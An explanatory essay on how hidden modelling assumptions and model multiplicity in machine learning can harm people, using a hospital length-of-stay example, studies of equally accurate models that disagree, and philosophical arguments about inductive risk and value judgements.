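# Hidden Modelling Assumptions in Machine Learning and the Harm They Cause

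## The three choices inside a statistical model

A statistical model is a mathematical description of how data came about, precise enough to assign probabilities to outcomes. In machine learning, programs work out the details of such a description from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals, banks, courts and welfare agencies use models to forecast what people will do or need, then act on the forecasts.

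A *modelling assumption* is a statement about the world that must be at least roughly true for a model's output to mean what its users think it means. Developers write down some of these assumptions, but others go unexamined and can harm people. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated rule rather than a learned model, but it shows the harm. Officials treated welfare recipients' yearly income as if it had arrived in equal fortnightly amounts, and raised debts against people whose earnings had been uneven.

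Yacoby (2026), in *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts*, sorts the subjective choices behind a machine-learning method into distributions, functional relationships and statistical dependencies, and teaches them to undergraduates at Wellesley College using the fictional example of an "Intergalactic Hypothetical Hospital".

### A hospital that predicts length of stay

Suppose a hospital wants to predict, on the day of admission, how many days a patient will stay. It has records of past admissions with each patient's age, diagnosis and length of stay. An analyst writes

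y = f(x; θ) + noise

where y is the length of stay in days, x stands for age and diagnosis, f is a formula, and θ (theta) stands for the numbers inside the formula that the analyst will estimate from the records. The noise is everything about a stay that age and diagnosis do not account for.

The *functional form* is the type of formula that links inputs to outputs. A simple one is a weighted sum, f = θ₀ + θ₁ × age + θ₂ × hip, where "hip" is 1 for a patient with a broken hip and 0 for everyone else. Under this formula, ten extra years of age add the same number of days to every stay. The analyst could multiply instead, so that ten extra years might lengthen any stay by 10%, which is about a third of a day on a three-day stay and two days on a twenty-day one. A neural network is a far more flexible type of formula, but somebody still picked it. In each case, one formula covers everybody. This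 can go wrong when the same inputs mean different things in different groups, a problem that Suresh and Guttag (2019) call "aggregation bias" in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. Their example is HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model of diabetic complications may suit none of them well.

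A *distributional assumption* is a choice about how a quantity varies over people, cases or time. The usual choice for the noise is the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which large errors are very rare and errors in either direction are equally likely. Hospital stays are distributed very differently. *Hospital length of stay* (Dehouche, Viravan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 46,364 records from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok. In paediatrics the median stay was 4 days, the mean just over 8 and the longest 272, with a standard deviation of about 16. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation would put roughly three in ten stays below zero days and make a 272-day stay practically impossible.

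The noise can be large, so it matters if a model gets it wrong. *A review of statistical estimators for risk-adjusted length of stay* (Moran and Solomon, 2012) compared twelve estimation methods on the same 111,663 stays in 131 intensive-care units in Australia and New Zealand. The inputs were much richer than age and diagnosis, and included a severity score and whether the patient was on a ventilator. The best method accounted for 22% of the variation in length of stay and the weakest for 17%, which left around four-fifths of the variation as noise.

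A *dependency assumption* is a choice about which variables or cases carry information about one another and which the model treats as independent. An analyst who treats every admission as a separate draw assumes that, once we know age and diagnosis, knowing about one stay doesn't help predict the next. In Siriraj's rehabilitation department, 304 patients accounted for all 994 admissions, so many rows describe the same person coming back. Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, argues that when a model leaves out such dependencies, cross-validation, the standard check in which analysts hold back part of the data and predict it from the rest, overstates the model's accuracy. Moran and Solomon got their best result from a method that gave each intensive-care unit its own baseline, which in effect drops the assumption that two stays in the same unit have nothing in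 common.

### Fitting the model and drawing it

To estimate the unknown numbers, analysts usually start from the *likelihood*: the probability that the model gives to the observed data, as a function of the model's parameters. A stripped-down version of the hospital model shows how it works. Leave out age and diagnosis, and suppose that every patient has the same chance p of going home on any given day. A stay of exactly y days then has probability (1 − p)^(y−1) × p, because the patient fails to leave y − 1 times and then leaves. For three stays of 2, 3 and 10 days the likelihood is

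L(p) = p(1 − p) × p(1 − p)² × p(1 − p)⁹ = p³(1 − p)¹²

At p = 0.5 this comes to about 0.00003, and at p = 0.2 it reaches its maximum of about 0.00055. *Maximum likelihood* fits a model by choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable, so the estimate here is 0.2, which implies an average stay of five days. This calculation already involves all three choices. Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the stays are independent, using one p for everyone is a very crude functional form, and the constant daily chance of discharge fixes the distribution. If the analyst returns to the formula with age and diagnosis and chooses normal noise, maximum likelihood becomes least squares.

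Because p is constant, the model gives a patient on day 30 the same expected remaining stay as a patient on day 1. But at Siriraj, the longer patients had been in hospital, the longer they could expect to remain. Dehouche and colleagues reproduce this pattern by giving each patient a personal p, drawn from a distribution that they estimate along with the rest of the model. Patients with a high p go home early, so those still in hospital on day 30 mostly have a low p. The personal p is a *latent variable*, a quantity that is in the model but not in the data.

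A *directed graphical model* is a diagram whose arrows show which variables a model lets depend directly on which others. For the hospital, picture four circles labelled age, diagnosis, home support and stay. Home support, meaning whether anyone can look after the patient after discharge, is latent, because the records have no column for it. One arrow runs from age to diagnosis. Three more run into stay, from age, from diagnosis and from home support. A box encloses all four circles, with a note that its contents repeat once per admission. In symbols, with the upright bar meaning "given":

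p(age, diagnosis, support, stay) = p(age) × p(diagnosis | age) × p(support) × p(stay | age, diagnosis, support)

To predict a stay without knowing the home support, the analyst averages the last term over the possible values of support, weighting each value by how common it is.

The arrows missing from the drawing are assumptions too. With no arrow from age to home support, the model treats a 90-year-old as no more likely than a 40-year-old to lack help at home. With no arrow from one admission's box to another's, it treats a patient's home support in March as unrelated to the same patient's home support in May. Both assumptions are almost certainly false, and a clinician could spot them in the drawing within a minute, which is much of the reason to draw the model. *Probabilistic ML*, the MOGU Lab textbook for Yacoby's course, presents a model as a story of how the data arose, and counts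 it as an advantage that writing the story requires listing the assumptions.

### Where the choices hide

Most working models come without such a list, and often the software has already made the choice. Suppose the hospital instead wants to predict whether a patient will stay longer than a week. The usual tool for such yes-or-no questions is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. A popular free version, *LogisticRegression* in the Python library scikit-learn, applies regularization by default, according to its documentation. Regularization is a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. It is mathematically equivalent to a prior belief that each weight is probably small, following a bell curve centred on zero. Because the penalty grows with the square of the weight, changing the unit of measurement changes the model. If an analyst enters age in decades instead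 of years, the same effect needs a weight ten times as large and carries a penalty a hundred times as heavy.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Sander Greenland argued over this default in *The default prior for logistic regression coefficients in Scikit-learn* (2019). Gelman thinks it is reasonable if users first put their inputs on a common scale, because estimates with no penalty, or a very weak one, tend to be noisy. Greenland, who works in epidemiology, objects that shrinking the effects of age and sex weakens any adjustment for them, and that most users will never notice and will defend their results by saying they followed accepted defaults. The default Gelman defends probably does more good than harm when the model is used only for forecasting, but Greenland's objection applies in full when a manager uses the same model to compare wards "adjusted for age".

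Some defaults can cause serious errors without being assumptions about the world. Dominici, McDermott and Hastie recount in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality* that in 2002 researchers found that a routine in the statistics package S-Plus could overestimate the health effects of air pollution, just as the US Environmental Protection Agency was finishing a review of that evidence. The fault was in the computation, because the default settings did not guarantee that the calculation had converged on its answer.

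The choice of loss function, the score that a program minimises when it fits a model, can also hide an assumption. If the score is average absolute error, the best single guess for every patient's length of stay is the median, whereas if it is average squared error, the best guess is the mean. For Siriraj's paediatric wards, the same data give a median of 4 days and a mean of just over 8. A manager who multiplied the median by expected admissions would plan for about half the bed-days the wards need.

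Data cleaning can determine the distribution before any modelling starts. *Dealing with highly skewed hospital length of stay distributions* (Williford, Haley and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier studies of hospital stays for childbirth typically trimmed the long stays or took logarithms so that conventional methods would fit. Moran and Solomon say they used no formal trimming, but they left out 141 patients who had spent more than 60 days in intensive care. Although these were about one patient in 800, they stayed 82 days on average and accounted for about 3% of all the days. The effect would be larger at Siriraj, where 6.7% of paediatric patients took up half of all paediatric bed-days. An analyst who deletes "outliers" from such data removes a good part of what the hospital has to plan for.

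Another choice is the prediction target. Developers often use a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one they care about. If the hospital wants to predict how long patients need care, the recorded stay is a proxy, and sometimes a poor one. In Siriraj's rehabilitation department, 144 stays ended on day 20, compared with 48 on day 19 and 60 on day 21. The spike reflects a department policy meant to hold down the average stay, not the pace of recovery, and a model that fits these records well will reproduce the policy. More data of the same kind would not help. Suresh and Guttag imagine a developer who trains a model on human ratings of job candidates' suitability and finds that it disfavours women. Collecting many more examples of women changes nothing, because the new ratings carry the same prejudice.

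### False assumptions and harmful ones

By now the hospital's model contains half a dozen false statements. These alone don't make it a bad model, since every model simplifies. The statistician George Box wrote in 1976 that all models are wrong and that the scientist therefore "must be alert to what is importantly wrong". SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) traces the passage to his article "Science and Statistics".

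Which assumptions matter depends on what people do with the output. Lumley (2024), in *Assumptions*, complains that statisticians talk about "the assumptions" of least squares as if there were one fixed list. Normal noise is an assumption of a particular theorem about the method. Without it, least squares still finds the best-fitting straight line, given enough independent data and a distribution that is not too extreme, but the analyst can no longer trust the stated range for an individual patient. A false bell curve is therefore acceptable if a hospital wants only the trend of average stay with age, but not if it uses the curve to decide how many beds to reserve for very long stays. Dehouche and colleagues hold that heavy-tailed data rule out least-squares regression altogether, which seems too strong because their heavy-tailed class includes the log-normal distribution. That distribution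 has a finite variance, so the method still works, though it may need a great many patients.

Lumley also distinguishes assumptions from choices. Sorting diagnoses into ten groups doesn't imply that patients within a group are alike, just as comparing smokers with non-smokers doesn't imply that all smokers are alike. The grouping becomes an assumption, in the sense used here, when someone interprets the output as if patients within a group were interchangeable.

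To call an assumption harmful takes more than showing that it is false. The test has three conditions:

1. The record identifies the assumption. Code, documentation, a published formula or an official inquiry shows what the developers took for granted.
2. A plausible alternative would have changed decisions about people, and not just the decimals in a forecast.
3. Someone has recorded actual damage, such as money lost, treatment delayed or a place refused.

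A real hospital model meets part of this. Marshall Chin, a physician at the University of Chicago, describes it in UChicago Medicine's interview *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*. The hospital's analysts wanted to find patients likely to leave early, so that case managers could remove anything that might delay them. Adding the patient's ZIP code made the predictions more accurate. But patients from poor or mainly African-American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the extra help would have gone to a whiter and more affluent group. The problem was the assumption that the patients most likely to leave early should get the help, rather than an error in the forecast. A different rule for allocating case managers would have changed who got one. The analysts noticed the problem in time, so there was no damage to record.

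Other cases lack evidence of the assumption or the harm. A company may keep its formula secret, so outsiders have to guess at the assumption. A patient who never got a case manager has no way of knowing that a model ranked her low, so the absence of recorded harm is weak evidence that none occurred.

Even where the damage is clear, the assumption may not have caused it. Suresh and Guttag keep a separate category, "deployment bias", for models that people use for something other than their purpose, as when courts use a tool that predicts future crime to help decide the length of a sentence. If a manager at our hospital treated the predicted stay as a deadline and sent patients home when it passed, a better noise distribution would not protect them. Nor would it stop an agency from acting without legal authority, ignoring complaints, or making people disprove a computer's figure with payslips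 they no longer have. These failures often occur alongside a bad assumption and make its effects worse, but they need different remedies. Anyone who blames the formula for all the damage will overestimate how much of it better statistics could have prevented.

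## Why data alone do not settle the choice

A developer can try to avoid bad assumptions by training a large neural network instead of choosing a formula. A network with enough units can approximate any curve, so it isn't limited to a straight line when the true relationship is curved. It can also learn that age matters more for one diagnosis than for another without anyone specifying this beforehand. But a model this flexible can fit the same records in many ways, and those fits can disagree about the next patient.

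### Two curves through the same patients

Suppose the hospital's records held only three patients, aged 40, 50 and 60, who stayed 3, 4 and 5 days. The straight line

stay = age/10 − 1

passes through all three points. So does the curve

stay = age/10 − 1 + (age − 40)(age − 50)(age − 60)/10,000

because the added term is zero at each of the three ages. Between 40 and 60 the two never differ by more than an hour. For a 90-year-old, the line predicts 8 days and the curve 14. With a minus sign in front of the added term, the prediction drops to 2 days.

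Testing on held-out patients would not help if they were also between 40 and 60, because the ordinary variation in hospital stays would hide a difference of an hour. Adding a thousand more patients in that age range would hardly help either.

Most people would choose the line. That preference is an *inductive bias*, meaning anything that leads a learning method to favour one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. Its sources include the functional form, the penalty on large weights that scikit-learn applies by default, the random initial weights and the point at which training stops. A developer who uses a huge network instead of the line still relies on an inductive bias, but one that is much harder to identify.

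### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results that people often cite as showing that no learning method is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone guesses from the previous days whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, whether it expects yesterday's taste to continue or to change.

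The general theorem extends this point to any yes-or-no prediction. Every learning method has an expected error of one half on cases outside its training data when the error is averaged uniformly over all possible labellings of the cases.

The result depends heavily on that uniform average. If all histories are equally likely, each morning is a separate toss of a fair coin, which nobody can learn to predict. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore regard the uniform average as an assumption that learning is impossible. The theorem shows that no procedure that uses only data can succeed in every possible world. Any procedure that works has a bias that happens to suit the world it is used in. The theorem does not show that all methods do equally well in the world we live in, or that picking the model with the worst held-out score is as sensible as picking the one with the best.

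Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods explicitly take two inputs, the data and a model. Least squares, for example, needs a formula before it can start. Once it has one, theory can guarantee that with enough data the method gets close to the best fit the formula allows. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise argues that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification. At the hospital, mathematics can therefore justify only how the line was fitted, not the choice of a line.

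*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case for large general-purpose models. It measures the complexity of a dataset by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Nearly all possible datasets are incompressible, and at most one string of bits in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. Real datasets compress well, and neural networks seem to be biased towards simple patterns too. Language models assigned higher probability to simple number sequences even before any training. Networks designed for photographs also learned to predict airline delays and clicks on advertisements, from tables that the researchers had rearranged into images. A single flexible model with a bias towards simplicity can therefore do well on many unrelated problems, and developers needn't design a separate model for each.

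This argument is a good answer to anyone who uses the theorem to claim that every problem needs its own method. It doesn't show that data alone can settle the choice, since it relies on an inductive bias and explains why that bias so often works. It also concerns average error on new cases from the same source as the training data. Goldblum and colleagues treat a model's performance on unfamiliar cases as a separate question, and the 90-year-old is an unfamiliar case.

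### What a very wide network does with its examples

For one idealised kind of network, mathematicians can write the inductive bias down. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which repeatedly nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. A nudge that corrects the prediction for one patient also moves the predictions for others, because all patients share the same parameters. For squared error and very small steps, the prediction f(x) for a patient x changes at the rate

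(1/N) × Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) × (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where the sum runs over the N training patients, yᵢ is the actual stay of patient i, and

K(x, xᵢ) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ) × (∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₚ)

sums over all the parameters θₚ. The function K is the *neural tangent kernel*. It is large when the adjustments that raise the prediction for patient i also raise it for patient x, so it measures how much one patient's record counts towards another's forecast.

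In an ordinary network, K depends on the current parameters, so it is random at the start and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, K approaches a fixed function that stays the same throughout training. That function depends only on the number of layers, the type of unit and the spread of the random starting weights. The trained network then equals its starting function plus a weighted sum of the terms K(x, xᵢ). This is a form of *kernel regression*, an older method that predicts a new case from its similarity to known ones. The architecture fixes the measure of similarity before training begins, and the data then determine the weights in the sum.

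Suppose a model predicts zero for everyone before training, and its only training patient is a 50-year-old who stayed in hospital for 4 days. After training, its prediction at age x is 4 × K(x, 50)/K(50, 50), where K is the kernel. If K is the product of the two ages, the prediction for a 90-year-old is 4 × 90/50 = 7.2 days. If K is a bell curve that fades over about ten years of age difference, the prediction is practically zero. Both kernels fit the training record perfectly. They are much simpler than the kernels of real networks.

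The kernel also determines which patterns a model learns first. Jacot and colleagues show that the error splits into independent patterns, each of which shrinks at its own exponential rate. If one pattern's rate is ten times another's, about 63% of the second remains when 99% of the first is gone. A developer who stops training early, a common precaution against fitting noise, therefore gets a model that has learned the patterns with the fastest rates but leaves much of the rest unlearned.

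Only part of this applies to the networks people use. The theorem describes the limit of infinite width, and at finite width the kernel changes as the network learns. Jacot and colleagues did find that wide networks came close to the limit on an artificial dataset and on images of handwritten digits. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reports similar theorems for several other architectures, again for sufficiently wide networks. So the result does not show that a hospital's network is equivalent to kernel regression, or that its architecture alone determines which inputs count as similar. The formula for the rate of change still holds for finite networks, with K depending on the architecture, the random starting point and the data seen so far. Someone chose the architecture, but the starting point usually comes from a random number generator.

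### Equal scores, different behaviour

By 2020 researchers had evidence of how much the random starting point can matter. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with equally good scores on held-out data. They distinguish this from a flaw in the data, such as when doctors draw ink marks around suspicious moles before photographing them, and the most accurate model for those photographs uses the ink. When a procedure is underspecified, a sound model scores just as well as an unsound one, and nothing in the procedure favours the sound model.

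An epidemic is a simple example. In the standard textbook model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Epidemiologists can estimate this growth rate from early case counts, but not β and D separately. A β of 0.2 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.1 a day, and so does a β of 1.1 with a D of 1. Yet about 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 0.4% in the second. The textbook model is exactly right in both cases, so even a correct functional form doesn't settle the forecast. Epidemiologists get around this by using outside knowledge, such as how long patients shed the virus.

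D'Amour and colleagues trained neural networks repeatedly, usually changing only the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. They then ran *stress tests*, which measure behaviour that the ordinary held-out score misses. Fifty copies of an image classifier had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

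The team also made a hundred versions of a language model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. To see how far each version relied on gender stereotypes, the team correlated its preferences with women's share of each profession in the United States. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and were only weakly related to accuracy.

A third experiment used the records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients to predict acute kidney injury. When staff order a blood test depends partly on how worried they are, but also on ward routine, which varies between hospitals. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that the diagnosis doesn't need, the 15 versions of the model got worse by different amounts. Two versions that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients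 or at different times.

The medical-imaging evidence in the same paper is weaker. The team trained only ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions, and only one of the four skin types they examined showed variation that chance could not easily explain. The networks are now many generations old, so the percentages are out of date. They may also understate the problem at the time, because the team mostly varied the random seed and left alone the many other choices a developer makes for convenience.

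### Measuring the disagreement

The general name for this situation is *model multiplicity*. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, give a formal definition, which they take from earlier work. Two models h₁ and h₂ exhibit multiplicity if

δᵢ(h₁, h₂) ≤ εᵢ for every performance measure i, and δ*(h₁, h₂) > ε*

Each δᵢ is the gap between the models on one measure, such as accuracy, and εᵢ is the largest gap at which they still count as equal. The starred δ measures another difference, usually how often the two models give different predictions for the same person. A hospital might treat two models as equally good if their accuracies are within one percentage point, and as conflicting if their predictions differ for more than 5% of patients. All the models within the tolerance of a reference model form its *Rashomon set*, named after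 Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime.

*Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) describes two common measures of disagreement between models. *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set disagrees with the reference model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people whose predictions could change if the developer replaced the reference model with one other model from the set. Suppose that among 100 patients, a second model disagrees with the reference on five, and a third disagrees on five others. Ambiguity is then 10% and discrepancy 5%. Adding models to the set can raise these figures but cannot lower them, so readers need to know how many models the researchers tried.

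Two recent studies measured disagreement between models in settings where it could affect people. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. The main experiment used 1,000 of them, 50 for each combination of five datasets and four architectures. Each group of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

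The 50% figure needs some care because a case counts as unstable if even one of 50 models disagrees with the rest, and the ultrasound dataset had just 546 training images and 156 test images. "Equally valid" is also too generous a description of some of these models. The researchers treated two models as indistinguishable if the margins of error around their accuracies overlapped, a lenient standard that ruled out only two of the 1,000. They also ran a stricter test that compared two models image by image. For one architecture on abdominal CT scans, only 6 of the other 49 networks were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images, although picking the best of 50 after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its advantage. The study did not track patient outcomes.

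The remaining 500 networks provide evidence on the claim about large models. Lockfisch and colleagues compared a network of 5.3 million parameters with a related one of 19.5 million. On breast ultrasound, the larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, accuracy and overall agreement barely changed, yet about 5% of the images switched between stable and unstable. The larger network reduced disagreement on the ultrasound images, where it also improved accuracy, but on the X-rays it mostly changed which patients the disagreement affected.

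Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement between models than the theory allows. They studied RisCanvi, a statistical tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess whether inmates will reoffend. They used records of 17,542 releases to build new scoring systems that add up whole-number points for 43 characteristics. Reoffending meant starting to serve a new prison sentence within five years. They found 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between demographic groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

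Two models picked at random from the 78 agreed about a random person 91% of the time, even though the points they gave to each characteristic varied a good deal. Singh and Castillo also proved that average agreement could be as low as about 54% for a pool of this size whose models are each wrong about 35% of the time, which was the error rate of the models they started from. They suggest that their extra requirements helped raise agreement. Every model had to lower a person's risk score for progress in rehabilitation and keep the gaps between groups small, which left less room to differ.

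Still, only about 70% of the 1,881 people got the same label from all 78 models. For the others, more than 500 people, the label depended on which model someone picked. Most of them had scores close to the cut-off.

Both studies hold the training records fixed, which hides another source of arbitrariness. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, point out that a record of who repaid a loan or fell ill shows only one of the ways events could have turned out. Someone with a 30% chance of falling ill appears in the data as a yes or no. If the outcomes had differed for a few hundred such people, the same procedure would have produced a different model, and everyone's forecast would have shifted a little. To measure this effect, the researchers redraw the outcomes, retrain the model and see how much each person's forecast varies. Redrawing requires the true probabilities,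 which nobody has, so they use the model's own estimates and acknowledge that this can bias the result.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to train several models and predict only when they agree. Lockfisch and colleagues tried sets of two, five and ten models that abstained unless the vote was unanimous. In most of their settings, this made predictions both more stable and more accurate. The hospital must pay for the extra computing and for doctors to take the cases the models decline. Some groups of patients may have more of their cases declined, since George and colleagues found that forecasts often vary more for some groups than for others. Models can also agree on a wrong answer. Some chest X-rays fooled every network in the same way, and checking for disagreement can't catch errors that all the models share.

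Averaging the models instead gives everyone an answer, but if several of them rely on ward routine, the average will too. D'Amour and colleagues warn that an average may do worse under stress than one carefully chosen model. An average is also harder to explain to the person it concerns.

Developers can also choose among the equally accurate models by a second criterion, such as simplicity, robustness or smaller gaps between groups (a later section covers the search for less discriminatory models). Sometimes this does not reduce accuracy. In a preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, and it predicted just as well on ordinary held-out records. But finding the alternatives takes computing time, and someone has to choose and defend the criterion.

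The same freedom lets people pick a model because its explanation is convenient. A lender could choose, from several equally accurate models, the one that appears to turn down applicants for their income rather than their address. Woźnica and colleagues compared AutoGluon and H2O, two popular programs that build and select models automatically, on 28 datasets. H2O's near-best models differed more in which inputs mattered, which left more room for this kind of selection. The researchers had to cap H2O at 20 models because of memory problems, so the comparison isn't entirely even.

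For decisions that punish, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with the average of their starting models, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high-risk from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Among the people released in 2019, that means roughly 200 fewer false alarms and 75 more missed reoffenders. The tool now in use misses 84% of reoffenders, far more than either option.

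Part of the gain may come from correcting an unbalanced training set. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the researchers could include only people who had already reoffended, because the five-year wait for the others was not over when the test year began. Reoffenders therefore made up about 55% of the training data but only 29% of the test group, and models trained that way will tend to overstate risk. Always taking the lowest score counteracts this. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the effect but argue that any tool trained on recent releases will have the same mismatch.

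Researchers can also edit the models until they agree. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) look for groups of cases on which two models conflict, check which model does worse there on held-out data, and adjust its predictions. In their experiments, this often brought disagreement close to zero while accuracy stayed competitive. A companion step, which they use mainly to prepare the data, finds people whose recorded outcome contradicts a confident average prediction. It can reverse those outcomes in the training data before the models are retrained. This corrects the data if the recorded outcome was a clerical error. But if every model predicted that a patient would go home early and she really did stay for a month, it removes the evidence that the models were wrong about her.

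## When a modelling choice is a value judgement

When several models fit the records equally well, somebody has to pick one. Philosophers of science have argued since the late 1940s about whether such choices can be free of moral judgement. The main argument that moral judgement is unavoidable rests on *inductive risk*, Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

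### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we would want more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

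Rudner was concerned with the moment of acceptance. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to choices that scientists make along the way, including methods, the classification of data and background assumptions. Applied to a model, it runs as follows:

1. The evidence fits more than one option, and the developer has to use one of them.
2. Any option could be wrong, and the developer can foresee some of the harm that would follow.
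3. Different mistakes hurt different people, so no option is safest for everyone.
4. People whose choices foreseeably affect others ought to take those effects into account, and developers are no exception.
5. The developer therefore ought to weigh the harms against each other, which is a value judgement.

Of the two formulas that fitted the hospital's three patients equally well, the straight line predicted a stay of 8 days for a 90-year-old and the curve predicted 14. The hospital might book a home-care worker to start on the predicted day of discharge. If staff use the line and the patient needs 14 days, the booking lapses and she goes home to an empty house. If they use the curve and she is ready after 8 days, she occupies a bed for six more days while somebody else waits for it.

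Let q be the probability that the curve is right, A the harm of a lapsed booking and B the harm of a blocked bed. The expected harm is q × A if we use the line and (1 − q) × B if we use the curve. If q is 0.2 and both harms are 1, the line is better, with an expected harm of 0.2 against 0.8. If a lapsed booking is five times as bad as a blocked bed, the line's expected harm rises to 1.0 and the curve is better, even though the patient records are the same.

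Douglas's own example is a choice of functional form with much larger stakes. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a long-term study of rats dosed with dioxin, with about 50 female rats at each dose. The lowest dose produced no significant rise in liver tumours. Some scientists concluded that dioxin is harmless below a threshold. Others pointed out that if the dose gave tumours to an extra 1% of rats, a group of 50 would be far too small to reveal it, so they preferred to extend the dose-response curve down to zero. Countries that assumed a threshold set limits about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the United States. Wrongly assuming a threshold would lead to more illness among the public, while wrongly extrapolating to zero would make industry pay for needless controls.

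### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses. If a test suggests that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus, the evidence might be good enough for a vet vaccinating pet monkeys but not for a physician vaccinating children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey argued that the scientist should instead give both of them the probability that the hypothesis is true and let each apply their own values.

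This is a good answer to the home-care calculation, which mixed a forecast with a decision. The hospital's developer could report a 20% chance that the curve is right and let the discharge team weigh whether to book home care. The team is accountable for that decision and may know, for example, that the patient's daughter lives next door.

However, the probabilities depend on how much weight the developer gives the line and the curve. Suppose the tool reports the chance that a 90-year-old will stay more than ten days, and that actual stays are normally distributed around the forecast with a standard deviation of three days. The chance is 25% according to the line and 91% according to the curve. An average that gives the line 80% of the weight is 38%, and an even split is 58%. The developer cannot determine the right weights from the three patients' records.

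Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that to state that a probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that it is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also conceded in a footnote that the difficulty might return in the choice of the function that turns evidence into probabilities (in the hospital, the model), a choice the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had called a practical decision.

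A developer who outputs only probabilities avoids choosing the threshold for action but still chooses the model. Douglas adds that public decision-makers never see many of the choices made within a study, so they cannot weigh the consequences themselves.

Still, this leaves less of the original argument than its supporters tend to suggest. The developer could set the weights based on an honest belief about how age affects recovery, without thinking about harm. Harm becomes relevant when the developer decides how much checking is enough, for example whether to find records of older patients before releasing the tool. It also matters when the developer decides how to present the result, since a bare "38%" hides that the two formulas gave 25% and 91%. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (Steele, 2012) defends Rudner's conclusion partly on the ground that advisers have to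 communicate their results in a particular form. For example, if the hospital wants a red, amber or green light beside each patient's name, someone has to set the cut-offs.

*To Hedge or Not to Hedge* (Ward and Creel, 2024) discusses a later defence of value-free science that doesn't need exact probabilities. The philosopher Gregor Betz proposes that scientists hedge each claim until it is practically certain. Scientists can give a range, show the results of several models, or state the assumption, as in "if the effect of age continues in a straight line after 60, she will stay 8 days". On his view, a claim as safe as "coal burns" carries negligible inductive risk. Experts could then supply the facts and leave the value judgements to democratically accountable decision-makers.

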